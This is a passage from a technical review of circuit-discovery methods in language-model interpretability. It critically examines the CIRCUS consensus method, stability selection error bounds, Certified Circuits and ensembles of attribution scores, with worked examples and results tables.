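The last circuit is 200 times larger than the first, but its IR is only 0.24 higher. A consensus can therefore be far smaller than the union and still have a fairly high IR. But a circuit of the same size chosen in another way might also have a fairly high IR, so the equal-size comparisons are the better test. In one run with 625 edges, the consensus scored 0.78 and the influence-ranked baseline scored 0.73.

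The consensus also leaves out influential edges. In the same run, the 625 core edges held 47% of the influence of all edges in the union, and 6,214 edges that appeared in only one or two views held another 45%. These figures suggest that Parekh's blog post is wrong to describe the discarded material as "mostly noise". The earlier version of the paper also says that low-agreement edges are not mere noise.

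To test how much the grid's consensus depends on the choice of configurations, Parekh resampled the 25 configurations with replacement 100 times. The 95% interval for the size of the consensus was 180 to 265 edges, which Parekh calls robust. The actual consensus has 180 edges, the bottom of the interval, because each resample leaves out some configurations, which can only enlarge the consensus or leave it unchanged. The interval therefore doesn't measure how the consensus would change if the analyst added a tighter configuration.

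### Patching the consensus nodes

The strongest evidence for CIRCUS comes from interventions on the model. Parekh describes copying the activations of the consensus nodes from a source prompt into a run on a target prompt with a different answer. "Recovery" measures how far this moves the output towards the source answer in logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. A larger recovery means that the patched nodes carry more of the information that determines the answer.

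| Nodes patched | Mean recovery over 20 prompts |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 19.4 |
| Random, same number | 6.8 |
| Matched on influence, same number | 1.6 |
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |

Patching the consensus nodes recovered 57% as much as patching the whole union, compared with 20% for random nodes. The consensus nodes did better than random nodes on 18 of the 20 prompts and better than the matched nodes on 17.

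Control nodes matched to the consensus nodes on influence score did much worse, which suggests that high influence scores are not the only reason the consensus nodes do well. However, the match may not have been close. Node pruning keeps the most influential nodes, so most nodes outside the consensus have less influence than those inside it. If the controls came from outside, there may have been few good matches.

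The matched nodes also did worse than random ones, which is odd. Ameisen and colleagues found that influence predicts how much a feature affects the output, so nodes chosen for their influence should generally do better. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as layer or token position. Location could affect the result because the earlier version of the paper describes patching the residual stream at each node's layer and position, which transfers everything the model has stored there, not just the feature in the graph. Copying the residual stream at the last token after the final layer would transfer the source prompt's output completely, whichever feature was selected there. Controls matched on layer and position as well as influence would show whether location explains the result.

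Patching nodes doesn't test the edges between them. The 625-edge consensus has 61 nodes, and any other set of edges connecting the same 61 nodes would get the same recovery score. CIRCUS is mainly a method for choosing edges, so this is a large gap in the evaluation.

### The same numbers for two different experiments

The earlier version of the paper reports the same three means, 19.4, 6.8 and 1.6, but describes a different procedure. In that version, Parekh first corrupted the run on a prompt, apparently by setting activations to zero at random locations, and then restored the original activations at the chosen nodes. Recovery was the resulting rise in the logit of the correct answer. The ceiling was 22.2 instead of 34.2, so the consensus nodes reached 87% of it instead of 57%. At least one of the two descriptions must be wrong or incomplete.

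The size of the effect also depended on the corruption. In a second experiment, Parekh corrupted half of the locations with activations from another prompt instead of zeros. Mean recovery was 7.3 for consensus nodes, 3.5 for random nodes and 0.4 for matched nodes. The order was the same, but the consensus nodes beat random nodes on only 12 of 20 prompts and matched nodes on 13, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from chance (sign test, $p = 0.50$ and $0.26$). This weaker result may be more reliable, because activations from another prompt are more like the model's normal activations than zeros are.

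A third experiment removed nodes instead of restoring them. Removing the consensus nodes changed the answer's logit by 22.2 on average. Removing random nodes changed it by 20.1, about 90% as much, and removing matched nodes changed it by 16.1. Removing many activations at once may damage the model so badly that it hardly matters which ones are removed.

### Two measures that use only the graph

Parekh also reports that the consensus has a 400 times lower Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence than the influence-ranked baseline. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Parekh uses it to compare how the full graph and the circuit divide attributed influence among the possible output tokens, whereas circuit research usually uses it to compare the outputs of the full model with those of the circuit running alone.

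Suppose the full graph sends 80% of its influence to "Paris" and 20% to "the". A circuit with the same 80:20 split has a divergence of zero, even if it retains only 1% of the total influence and couldn't produce the answer by itself. A circuit with a 90:10 split has a divergence of 0.04, however much influence it retains. The measure can therefore show that a circuit underrepresents some output tokens, but not that it reproduces the model's behaviour.

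The factor of 400 also depends almost entirely on one prompt. Over 20 prompts, the divergence averaged 0.001 for the consensus and 0.40 for the baseline, whose standard deviation was 1.74. Since divergences can't be negative, these baseline figures are possible only if one prompt had a value near 8 and the others were close to zero. The consensus had the lower divergence on 17 of the 20 prompts, so its advantage was consistent even though the average exaggerates its size.

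The other measure tests whether more stable edges matter more. Parekh set single edges to zero in the attribution graph and recorded how much total influence fell. The rank correlation between this fall and the stability score was only 0.29. The average fall was about 18 times larger for edges in all three views than for edges in two. A few edges with very large effects could explain why the means differed so much despite the low rank correlation.

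Parekh attributes the modest correlation partly to having only three stability levels, but this can't explain all of it. If the sample consisted of the 116 three-view edges and 284 two-view edges for which the paper reports averages, perfect separation of the two groups would give a correlation of about 0.79. In that sample, a correlation of 0.29 means that a three-view edge would have a larger effect than a two-view edge only about two times in three. Stability and effect also both come from the same graph, so even a high correlation would not have shown that stable edges matter more in the model.

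### Would one tight configuration do as well?

The nested rows in the table of results allow a comparison with ordinary pruning, because the nested consensus is the view from (0.6, 0.95). Its mean IR was 0.817 on Gemma and 0.886 on Llama, compared with 0.808 and 0.892 for the nine-configuration consensus. These differences are small relative to the standard deviation between prompts, which is about 0.05. The single view also beat the influence-ranked baseline on all 70 prompts, while the nine-configuration consensus lost on four. The comparison is rough because the circuits may differ in size and each family's baselines come from a different union.

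Parekh also compared the consensus with the best single configuration for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results. With the same number of edges, the best configuration retained more influence than the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts, but the consensus was within 0.02 of it on every prompt.

Parekh argues that an analyst couldn't make this choice in practice without knowing the right answer for each input. But calculating IR requires only the attribution graph, so the analyst could score every view and keep the highest-scoring one without running the model again. A better objection is that the view with the highest IR may not be the most faithful.

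The experiments lack a direct comparison between the consensus and the view that combines the family's lowest node and edge thresholds, and the two may be identical. Parekh reports, from leaving out one configuration at a time, that no single configuration drives the nine-configuration consensus. In a crossed family, however, several configurations can share the same lowest threshold, so leaving one out may not change the consensus even if those two thresholds determine it.

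The 25-configuration grid already includes the tightest pair, so Parekh could make the comparison without more pruning. The view from that pair must contain all 180 edges of the consensus. If it has no others, the other 24 configurations did not change the strict consensus. If it has more, aggregation removed the extra edges, and the next step would be to test whether removing them improved the explanation.

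That second test should use circuits of equal size, because pooling different sizes can reverse the result. In Mahale's comparison of discovered circuits with random sets of edges, the discovered circuits led to conflicting statements about the model more often than the random sets did when all sizes were pooled (73% against 68%), but less often among circuits of the same size (27% against 42%).

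The most direct test would be to run the model, or the replacement model built from transcoders, with only the selected edges active and compare its output with the original. The earlier version of the paper lists this as future work. Parekh acknowledges that the experiments cover only short factual prompts and models with one to two billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to more complex behaviour or larger models.

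### Follow-up work

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published. *Circuit Condensation* cites CIRCUS as an example of research on agreement and stability but doesn't repeat the tests.

In an abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Parekh reports that the consensus circuits are 28 times smaller than the union and retain 86% of the influence. The reported advantage on 94% of Gemma prompts and 95% of Llama prompts is probably the earlier result, since those percentages match 47 of 50 and 19 of 20. The new finding is that the advantage also held on 50 reasoning tasks covering arithmetic, commonsense and science.

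The abstract also calls the share of influence retained a "certificate", because a smaller share provably means a less faithful circuit. But in the earlier experiments, the share for a single graph ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 depending on which grid edges the analyst kept. Any cutoff for an acceptable share would therefore also have to specify the thresholds and the consensus level.

When used to flag doubtful outputs for human review, the share has a precision of 0.78, a recall of 0.90 and a computing overhead of 16%. If 100 outputs needed review, it would flag 90 of them and about 25 that didn't need it. How good these results are depends on how common doubtful outputs are. If three quarters of all outputs needed review, flagging everything would give a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1.

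A simpler system might use the model's probability for its own answer, which requires no attribution graph. In the earlier experiments, influence retained had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the target token's probability over 20 prompts, although the 95% interval was wide (0.28 to 0.89). The two signals may therefore overlap considerably. Comparing them on the same outputs would show whether the consensus circuit identifies errors that the probability misses.

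## Random resampling and what it can guarantee

CIRCUS takes its counting rule from stability selection, a statistical method that reruns a selection procedure on random halves of the data. Counting over random halves, unlike counting over hand-picked thresholds, can limit the expected number of false selections. A newer method, Certified Circuits, uses random resampling to find circuits that withstand small changes to the dataset.

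### Stability selection and its error bound

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, wanted to pick a few relevant variables out of thousands, such as the genes that affect how fast a bacterium makes vitamin B2. A standard tool for this is the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A stronger penalty keeps fewer variables, but it is hard to know how strong to make it. Their procedure has four steps:

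1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half at every setting on a list.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and record, for each variable and setting, the share of halves in which the method selected the variable.
4. Keep the variables whose share reaches a threshold $t$ at one or more settings.

They tried this on 115 samples with 4,088 genes, after shuffling the values of all but six genes so that the shuffled ones carried no information. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. Three of the six unshuffled genes stood out in the lasso's coefficients, and at least four stood out in the selection shares.

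The method comes with a theorem. If $V$ is the number of irrelevant variables that it keeps, then

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2t - 1)\,p}$$

where $E(V)$ is the expected value of $V$, $p$ is the total number of variables, $q$ is the average number that the method selects from one half at any of the settings, and $t$ is above 0.5. With $p = 10{,}000$, $q = 100$ and $t = 0.9$, the bound is $10{,}000 / (0.8 \times 10{,}000) = 1.25$ false selections.

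The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the method does no worse than random guessing, and that irrelevant variables are exchangeable, so relabelling them would not change the pattern of selections. In the example, the method then selects a given irrelevant variable from a random half with probability at most $q/p$, or 1%. Two halves that don't overlap are independent, so the probability of selecting it from both is at most 0.01%. A variable selected from 90% of all halves must be selected from both halves in at least 80% of the splits. An irrelevant variable is selected from both halves in at most 0.01% of splits on average, so the probability that it reaches 80% is at most 0.0001/0.8, or 0.000125. Multiplying by 10,000 variables gives an expected total of at most 1.25 irrelevant variables selected.

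Exchangeability is a strong assumption, because a method is more likely to select an irrelevant variable if it is correlated with a relevant one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real genetic datasets that probably violate this assumption, and simulated the outcomes so that they knew which variables mattered. The number of false selections stayed well controlled at their stated target of 2.5, which is stricter than the 4 that the formula gives for their settings.

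In other tests, the average number of false selections sometimes exceeded the bound. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) tested three selection methods with the bound set to 1. The average was 0.20 for the lasso, 1.27 for a version that selects variables in groups, and 4.95 for a third method that uses more of the data's structure. The average varied even more with the kind of data. It was 12.95 for one kind and less than 0.01 for three others.

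When the bound does hold, it is often far too conservative. In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated datasets with 1,000 variables, 20 of them relevant. Stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the relevant variables. The lasso with cross-validation selected about 14 relevant variables and more than 50 irrelevant ones.

### A version with weaker assumptions

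Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, draw the halves in complementary pairs, so the two halves in each pair share no observations. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, whereas the original theorem applies to the average over all possible halves. Their bound still assumes independent observations, but not exchangeability or a method that beats random guessing.

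In exchange, the bound covers a different kind of error. It limits the number of selected variables that have a low selection probability, meaning that the method would rarely select them from a random half. If $L$ is the set of variables with a selection probability of at most $\theta$, then

$$E(\text{kept variables in } L) \le \frac{\theta}{2t - 1} \times E(\text{variables in } L \text{ selected from one half})$$

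With $\theta = 0.01$ and the other numbers from the example, the bound is again at most 1.25, but it now applies only to variables that the method selects from no more than 1% of halves. It doesn't cover an irrelevant variable that the method selects from 95% of halves, and stability selection will probably keep that variable.

Shah and Samworth also tighten the bound for cases where the share of pairs in which both halves select a given variable has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs, this lowers the limit in the example from 1.25 to 0.43.

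This version suits circuits better than the original. Almost every edge in a neural network has some effect on the output, so it is unclear which edges count as irrelevant. Selection probability is well defined for any edge and any discovery method, although a high probability doesn't show that the edge matters.

### Why the bound does not cover a list of thresholds

Parekh says the stability score has no formal guarantee because the list of configurations is fixed and not exchangeable. Even exchangeable configurations would not be enough, because the proof of the original guarantee relies on two independent halves of the data. CIRCUS has only one set of scores, so an error in a score affects every view. Parekh also describes the original guarantee as control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false, but the theorem limits the expected number of false selections.

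Suppose none of 10,000 edges has a real effect, but the attribution method gives 100 of them very large scores. Every configuration keeps those 100 edges, so all of them enter the strict consensus. With $q = 100$, $p = 10{,}000$ and $t = 1$, the formula would give an upper bound of one false edge. Adding more configurations would not remove any of the 100, but a second independent dataset might.

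Stability selection also uses a list of settings, but its guarantee doesn't come from the list. Since $q$ counts every variable selected at any setting, adding settings can raise $q$ but never lower it, and a higher $q$ weakens the bound. If a looser setting doubled $q$ to 200 in the earlier example, the bound would rise from 1.25 to 5.

An attribution graph for one prompt has no dataset to split in half, so resampling makes sense only for task circuits. The bootstrap filter of Nikankin and colleagues resamples a task's prompts with replacement, but Shah and Samworth note that most of their own theoretical arguments don't apply to bootstrap samples.

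### How Certified Circuits works

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask the narrower question of whether a few changes to the dataset could reverse the decision to include a component. Their method can wrap around any circuit discovery algorithm, and the components can be neurons or edges.

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
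2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Mark a component "in" if its probability of inclusion is above $t$, "out" if its probability of exclusion is above $t$, and abstain otherwise.

Because 1,000 runs only estimate these probabilities, the method uses a statistical test, corrected for the number of components, to keep the chance of any wrong decision below 0.1%. The certified circuit consists of the components marked "in".

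The certificate covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where one edit adds, removes or replaces an example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $t = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the ratio is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 = 5.67$, so the certificate covers five edits.

The formula comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which used random deletion to protect malware detectors against small changes to a file. Suppose someone replaces $r$ of the examples. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the random deletion removes all of the replaced examples, so the algorithm sees the same data as before and returns the same circuit. At worst, every other run switches from including the component to excluding it. If the component's original share of the votes was $\mu$, its new share is therefore at least

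$$\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^r$$

For a share of 0.95 and five edits, this is $0.95 - 1 + 0.59 = 0.54$, which is still a majority. With six edits it is 0.48, so the majority could flip.

The theorem in *Certified Circuits* goes further than this, stating that a component marked "in" would receive the same mark on the edited dataset. The proof shows only that a majority of runs would still include it. A vote of 54% is well short of the 95% needed for certification, so the method could abstain when rerun and return a different circuit. With these settings, even a component with a unanimous vote could drop to 90% after one edit, so the argument doesn't guarantee that any component would pass again. It also doesn't cover components on which the method abstained, which might join the circuit after an edit.

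### Tests on image networks and GPT-2 small

Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary ones from the same discovery algorithms. For image classes, they scored ResNet-101's channels by relevance, using 50 photographs per class. For GPT-2 small, they scored edges with EAP-IG, using 100 prompts per task. To test each circuit, they switched off everything outside it and measured how often the model still gave the correct answer. They measured a circuit's size as the share of channels or edges it contains.

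| Test data | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Ordinary size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Objects in unusual settings (OOD-CV) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Photographs that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| IOI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Greater-Than | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
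| Harder IOI with distracting text | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The GPT-2 results show that certification can reduce a circuit's size without lowering its accuracy. For the Greater-Than task, it left about 325 edges instead of 1,300.

The image results look more impressive but are harder to interpret, because Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the full model recognises 7% of the images and the certified circuit 94%. A faithful explanation should reproduce the model's failures, so accuracy this far above the model's suggests bias towards the class. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how strong the bias is.

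The comparison also reports each method's accuracy at its best circuit size, and the ImageNet row uses the same photographs to discover and test circuits. The gains also depend on the scoring method and the architecture. On ImageNet, certification raised accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.82 when the scores were average activations. On a vision transformer, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

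Anani and colleagues isolated the effect of the strict threshold by keeping every channel that appeared in more than half of the same 1,000 runs, with no further test. The resulting majority-vote circuit was more accurate than the ordinary circuit but much less accurate than the certified one. Averaging over subsamples therefore explains only part of the certified circuit's gain.

Certified circuits agreed closely across 40 random seeds. The mean Jaccard index over 100 ImageNet classes was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. Every seed used the same photographs and changed only the random deletions, so the result shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the votes. Anani and colleagues present it as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured, but the bootstrap experiments were a harder test because they changed the dataset itself.

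Anani and colleagues made a closer comparison by rediscovering the circuits on the shifted image datasets. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did, although both varied widely on one dataset. The comparison used the circuit size where certification had the largest advantage in accuracy, which may have favoured the certified circuits.

### Large certificates leave little data

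The main image results used $t = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, settings that certify only one edit to a set of 50 photographs. A bootstrap resample typically leaves out about 18 of the 50, and a new sample may have no photographs in common with the original set. A certificate for one edit therefore provides very little evidence about whether another researcher with different photographs would find the same circuit.

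Covering more edits requires deleting more data. With 50 photographs per class, accuracy fell noticeably when Anani and colleagues certified circuits for 11 or 59 edits, because each run used only a few images. With 1,000 photographs, circuits certified for 59 edits were more accurate than ordinary circuits on all five image datasets.

The GPT-2 circuits have certificates for 8 to 59 edits, but the larger numbers raise a problem. For Greater-Than and the harder IOI task, $p_{\text{del}}$ was 0.99 and the dataset had 100 prompts, so each run kept one prompt on average. About 37% of runs ($0.99^{100}$) would keep none. If those runs counted as votes against every edge, no edge could get more than about 63% of the votes, yet the thresholds were 85% to 95%. The implementation must therefore handle empty datasets differently, but Anani and colleagues don't describe how.

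The resampling procedure might draw again whenever a dataset is empty. However, the formula gives such high numbers only because it counts empty datasets, which are the same before and after any edit. Without those runs, the same argument at $t = 0.9$ would cover 29 replaced prompts instead of 50.

Heavy deletion also changes which edges pass. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates can use different circuits. Suppose an edge matters a lot for half the templates and not at all for the rest. Runs on 50 mixed prompts would probably almost always include the edge, because its average score is high. With one prompt per run, it would appear in about half the runs, and the method would abstain. A circuit certified for many edits may therefore contain mainly the edges that nearly every prompt uses.

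### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate applies to one discovery algorithm at one cutoff. For example, if an edge ranks fifth in every run, the method marks it "in" when the algorithm keeps ten edges and "out" when it keeps three. The runs are unanimous at each cutoff, and both certificates are valid.

Nor does the certificate show that the circuit is correct. An algorithm that consistently overstates an edge's effect would get that edge certified too.

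Other methods certify how well a circuit matches the model. *Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses formal verification to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. According to Anani and colleagues, this method is limited to small models and datasets because it relies on exact verification. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for how closely a circuit matches the model under interventions, and applies them to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Such intervals could accompany a certified circuit.

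### The cost of resampling

Varying the thresholds requires only one attribution run, and in CIRCUS it added 5.5% to the running time. Resampling can take much longer. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that fitting the lasso to 100 half-samples takes 25 times as long as a single fit when there are more variables than observations. Rerunning circuit discovery 1,000 times for one ImageNet class would have taken Anani and colleagues 1,007 seconds, compared with about one second for a single run.

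They reduced this to 2.4 seconds by scoring each photograph once and storing the results. For each subsample, they only had to combine the stored scores and select the highest. The same shortcut should work for EAP and EAP-IG, which score each prompt pair separately and then combine the scores. It would not work for ACDC, which scores edges as it removes them.

### Resampling data and varying thresholds together

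With stored scores, an analyst could vary the data and the thresholds together. The analyst would combine the scores within each random half of the prompts and select a circuit under every configuration. Fifty pairs of halves and nine configurations would require 900 selections but only one attribution run per prompt.

The table gives invented results for three edges under a tight and a loose threshold.

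| Edge | Share of halves, tight threshold | Share of halves, loose threshold | Share of all selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

B and C have the same overall share, but B's inclusion depends on the threshold and, at the loose setting, hardly on the data, while C's inclusion depends on the data at both settings. More prompts might settle whether C belongs in the circuit, but they wouldn't help the analyst choose a threshold for B.

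Several rules can turn such a table into a circuit with an error bound. With $t = 0.9$, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's rule keeps A and B, since each reaches 0.9 at at least one threshold. A stricter rule that requires 0.9 at both thresholds keeps only A. Every edge that passes the stricter rule also passes at the tight threshold, so the bound for the tight threshold alone, which has a smaller $q$, still applies.

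Melikechi and Miller average over the settings instead. They convert each share $x$ above one half to $(2x - 1)^2$, or to $(2x - 1)^3$ in another version, and count lower shares as zero. In one simulation with 15 relevant variables, older versions of stability selection found two or three of them. The squared version found six and the cubed version eight, with one false selection. For a single setting with 50 pairs, $p = 10{,}000$, $q = 100$ and a required share of 0.9, the squared version lowers the limit on false selections from 1.25 to about 0.03. But it requires a stronger assumption about how rarely an irrelevant variable appears in all four halves of two random pairs. Those pairs reuse the same data, so their results are not independent.

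The analyst could also treat the whole CIRCUS procedure as the selection method. They would find the strict consensus across configurations for each half of the prompts, then keep the edges that appear in at least 90% of these consensus circuits. Shah and Samworth's theorem holds for any selection method, including this one. If the consensus from one half contained 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on average, the expected number of kept edges with a below-average selection probability would be at most $300^2 / (0.8 \times 32{,}491)$, or about 3.5.

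Mahale also varied the threshold and the prompts together, but did so to measure disagreement rather than to build a circuit with an error bound. Mahale states that the results don't support blaming random seeds for the disagreement. If that is true more generally, resampling the data without varying the analyst's other choices would miss much of the instability.

The bound requires the prompts to be independent draws, so near-copies of the same sentence would weaken it. The thresholds must also be fixed or computed from the half under analysis alone. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which combines complementary pairs with random noise added to the variables, states this condition explicitly. A cumulative threshold of 80% meets the condition if the total is computed from the same half. Choosing 80% because it gave a readable circuit on the full dataset would violate it.

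## Combining attribution scores from several methods or model variants

CIRCUS and Certified Circuits select a set of edges many times, then count how often each edge appears. An analyst can instead combine the scores first and then apply the cutoff once. The scores can come from several attribution methods applied to one model, from slightly altered copies of that model, or from separately trained models. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between these sources, but the result may no longer describe the original model.

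### Averaging first or selecting first

Suppose three methods score three edges on the same scale, and the cutoff is 0.5.

| Edge | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Average | Methods that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 |

Averaging the scores before applying the cutoff keeps edges A and C, while applying the cutoff to each method's scores and then taking a majority vote keeps B and C. The average depends on how far each score is from the cutoff, but the vote depends only on whether each score passes it. One method's extreme score can therefore be enough to include an edge under averaging, as with A, but it adds only one vote.

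The vote also depends on the selection rule. If each method kept its top two edges instead, A would get two votes and B one, and the vote would agree with the average.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, also tried taking each edge's minimum or maximum score. They compared the minimum to an intersection of circuits and the maximum to a union. In the example, only edge C has a minimum of at least 0.5, and only C is in all three sets. All three edges have a maximum of at least 0.5, and each is in at least one set.

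The match is exact for an absolute cutoff, but not for top-k selection. Edges C and A have the highest minimum scores, but only C is in every method's top two. The match can also fail for signed scores. If two methods give an edge 0.5 and −0.6, the minimum is −0.6, and a ranking by absolute value treats the edge as strong even though its two scores have opposite signs. Mondorf and colleagues got their best results from the mean.

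### A common scale and a common sign

Averages are sensitive to units. If method 1 used units that made its scores ten times larger, the averages would be 3.27 for A, 2.05 for B and 3.20 for C. The combined ranking would change from C, A, B to A, C, B, which is method 1's own ranking. A vote on top-k sets avoids this problem because each set depends only on the ranking within one method.

Mondorf and colleagues treat the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG as comparable because all three estimate the effect of patching an edge. They also tried information flow routes, a method that scores the edges into each node so that the scores add up to 1. To combine it with the others, they normalised every method's scores in the same way. The results were clearly weaker than EAP-IG alone, and Mondorf and colleagues left information flow routes out of their final entries.

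Analysts can also divide each method's scores by their overall size or replace them with ranks. Ranks remove differences of scale but lose the size of the gaps between scores, so 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 become first, second and third.

Averaging attribution scores can hide an important feature when methods disagree on its sign. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) give the example of three methods that score a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, which average to zero however large $v$ is. They instead average the features' ranks by absolute score and add a penalty when the signs disagree. This keeps the feature in the explanation, but the ranking does not show whether the feature raises or lowers the output.

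Some sign differences are only a matter of convention, and the analyst should correct them before averaging. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), three models classify the same input. If one predicts the opposite class from the other two, its scores explain a different prediction, so the procedure reverses their signs.

### Ensembles of circuit discovery methods

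Mondorf and colleagues entered three ensembles in the shared task based on MIB, the benchmark that tests circuits at many sizes. The simplest ensemble averages the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. It requires running three methods but no further training.

Their second ensemble applies the methods in sequence, using edge pruning to refine the EAP-IG scores. Edge pruning learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each edge, without changing the model's weights. An edge with a mask value of 1 carries its normal activation, one with a value of 0 carries the corrupted activation, and values in between blend the two.

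Mondorf and colleagues rank the absolute EAP-IG scores within each layer, use the ranks to set the starting masks, and then train the masks for 1,000 steps on each task. Because masks have no sign, the researchers take the signs either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of a task metric with respect to the mask.

The hybrid averages the trained mask scores with the scores from the three EAP variants, so it needs the extra training too. The table gives the results on the private test sets. Higher CPR (task performance) and lower CMD (distance from the full model) are better.

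| Method | Mask training | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 on IOI | CPR, Qwen-2.5 on MCQA | Mean CPR | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | no | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants | no | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, then edge pruning | yes | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | yes | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

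Simple averaging raised CPR on both IOI cases but lowered it on the multiple-choice questions (MCQA), leaving the mean unchanged at 1.59. These results don't support the paper's description of the gains from averaging as consistent.

Arad and colleagues list the scores of the three EAP variants separately, and their EAP-IG figures match those that Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test sets. On those sets, the average scored higher on IOI than any of its members. For Qwen it scored 1.83, while plain EAP scored 0.26 and the other two scored 1.63 each. On MCQA, the average scored 0.99, between its best member (1.16) and its worst (0.77). An average can therefore score well even when one of its members is weak, but it does not reliably beat the best member.

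The small MCQA test sets also make these results noisy. The simple average fell from 0.99 on the public set to 0.79 on the private set, while the edge-pruning ensemble rose from 0.99 to 1.16.

The hybrid matched or beat both other ensembles on CPR in all three cases. However, Mondorf and colleagues chose the edge-pruning settings by minimising CMD minus CPR on validation data, so the two trained ensembles had the advantage of being tuned for the benchmark. The hybrid's gain is also confined to CPR, which rewards circuits for outperforming the model. Its CMD was slightly worse than EAP-IG's in both IOI cases and slightly better on MCQA. These results are good evidence that the hybrid finds edges that help with the task, but not that it explains the model better.

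It is also unclear how much each method contributed to the hybrid. The paper explains how to restore the signs of the masks but doesn't mention rescaling the masks to match the EAP scores. If the EAP scores were much smaller than 1, the masks would largely determine the ranking, and the EAP scores would mainly affect the order of edges with equal masks.

### Ensembles of explanations from one trained model

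Combining explanations of a single model is an older idea. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposed a framework for it, including a combined Shapley value designed to change as little as possible when the input changes.

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) studied when an ensemble of heat maps does better than its best member. They applied ten attribution methods to two image classifiers and looked for the 20 most important 14-pixel-wide patches in each image. They combined the methods by averaging and by four voting rules, including the Borda count, which gives each patch points for its place in each method's ranking.

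The theory behind such rules assumes that each ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and that rankings become exponentially rarer the further they are from it. Since the true ranking is unknown, Xu and colleagues used the ensemble's ranking in its place. They kept the smallest number of top explanations whose distances from the ensemble passed a statistical test for this exponential pattern.

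The table shows how well ResNet-18 still classified images after they masked the selected patches. A lower score means that the patches mattered more.

| Explanation | ImageNet | Skin images (DermaMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Schulze voting, all ten | 0.39 | 0.55 |
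| Schulze voting, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The simple average scored worse than the best single method on both datasets, while the filtered ensembles scored better. However, on a related ImageNet score based on whether the prediction changed, the filtered ensembles did worse than the best single method, at 0.37 to 0.43 against 0.34 (lower is again better).

These results suggest that an ensemble can resolve disagreement when the methods' rankings vary around a common one. If half the methods rank a dog's head first and half rank the grass first, there may be no common ranking to recover. But the filter also discards some methods, and dropping weak ones would help even if the noise pattern didn't matter. A fairer control would combine the same number of top explanations without the statistical test. One argument for ensembles is that an analyst may not know in advance which single method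 is best.

Vascotto and colleagues (2024) also combined methods on one trained network, but measured local robustness, or how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They used integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layerwise relevance propagation, which all pass information backwards through the network. For each row of a data table, they generated 100 slightly altered versions by moving the row towards the centre of a nearby cluster of real data. They discarded versions that changed the prediction, then averaged the rank correlations between the original row's explanation and those of the remaining versions.

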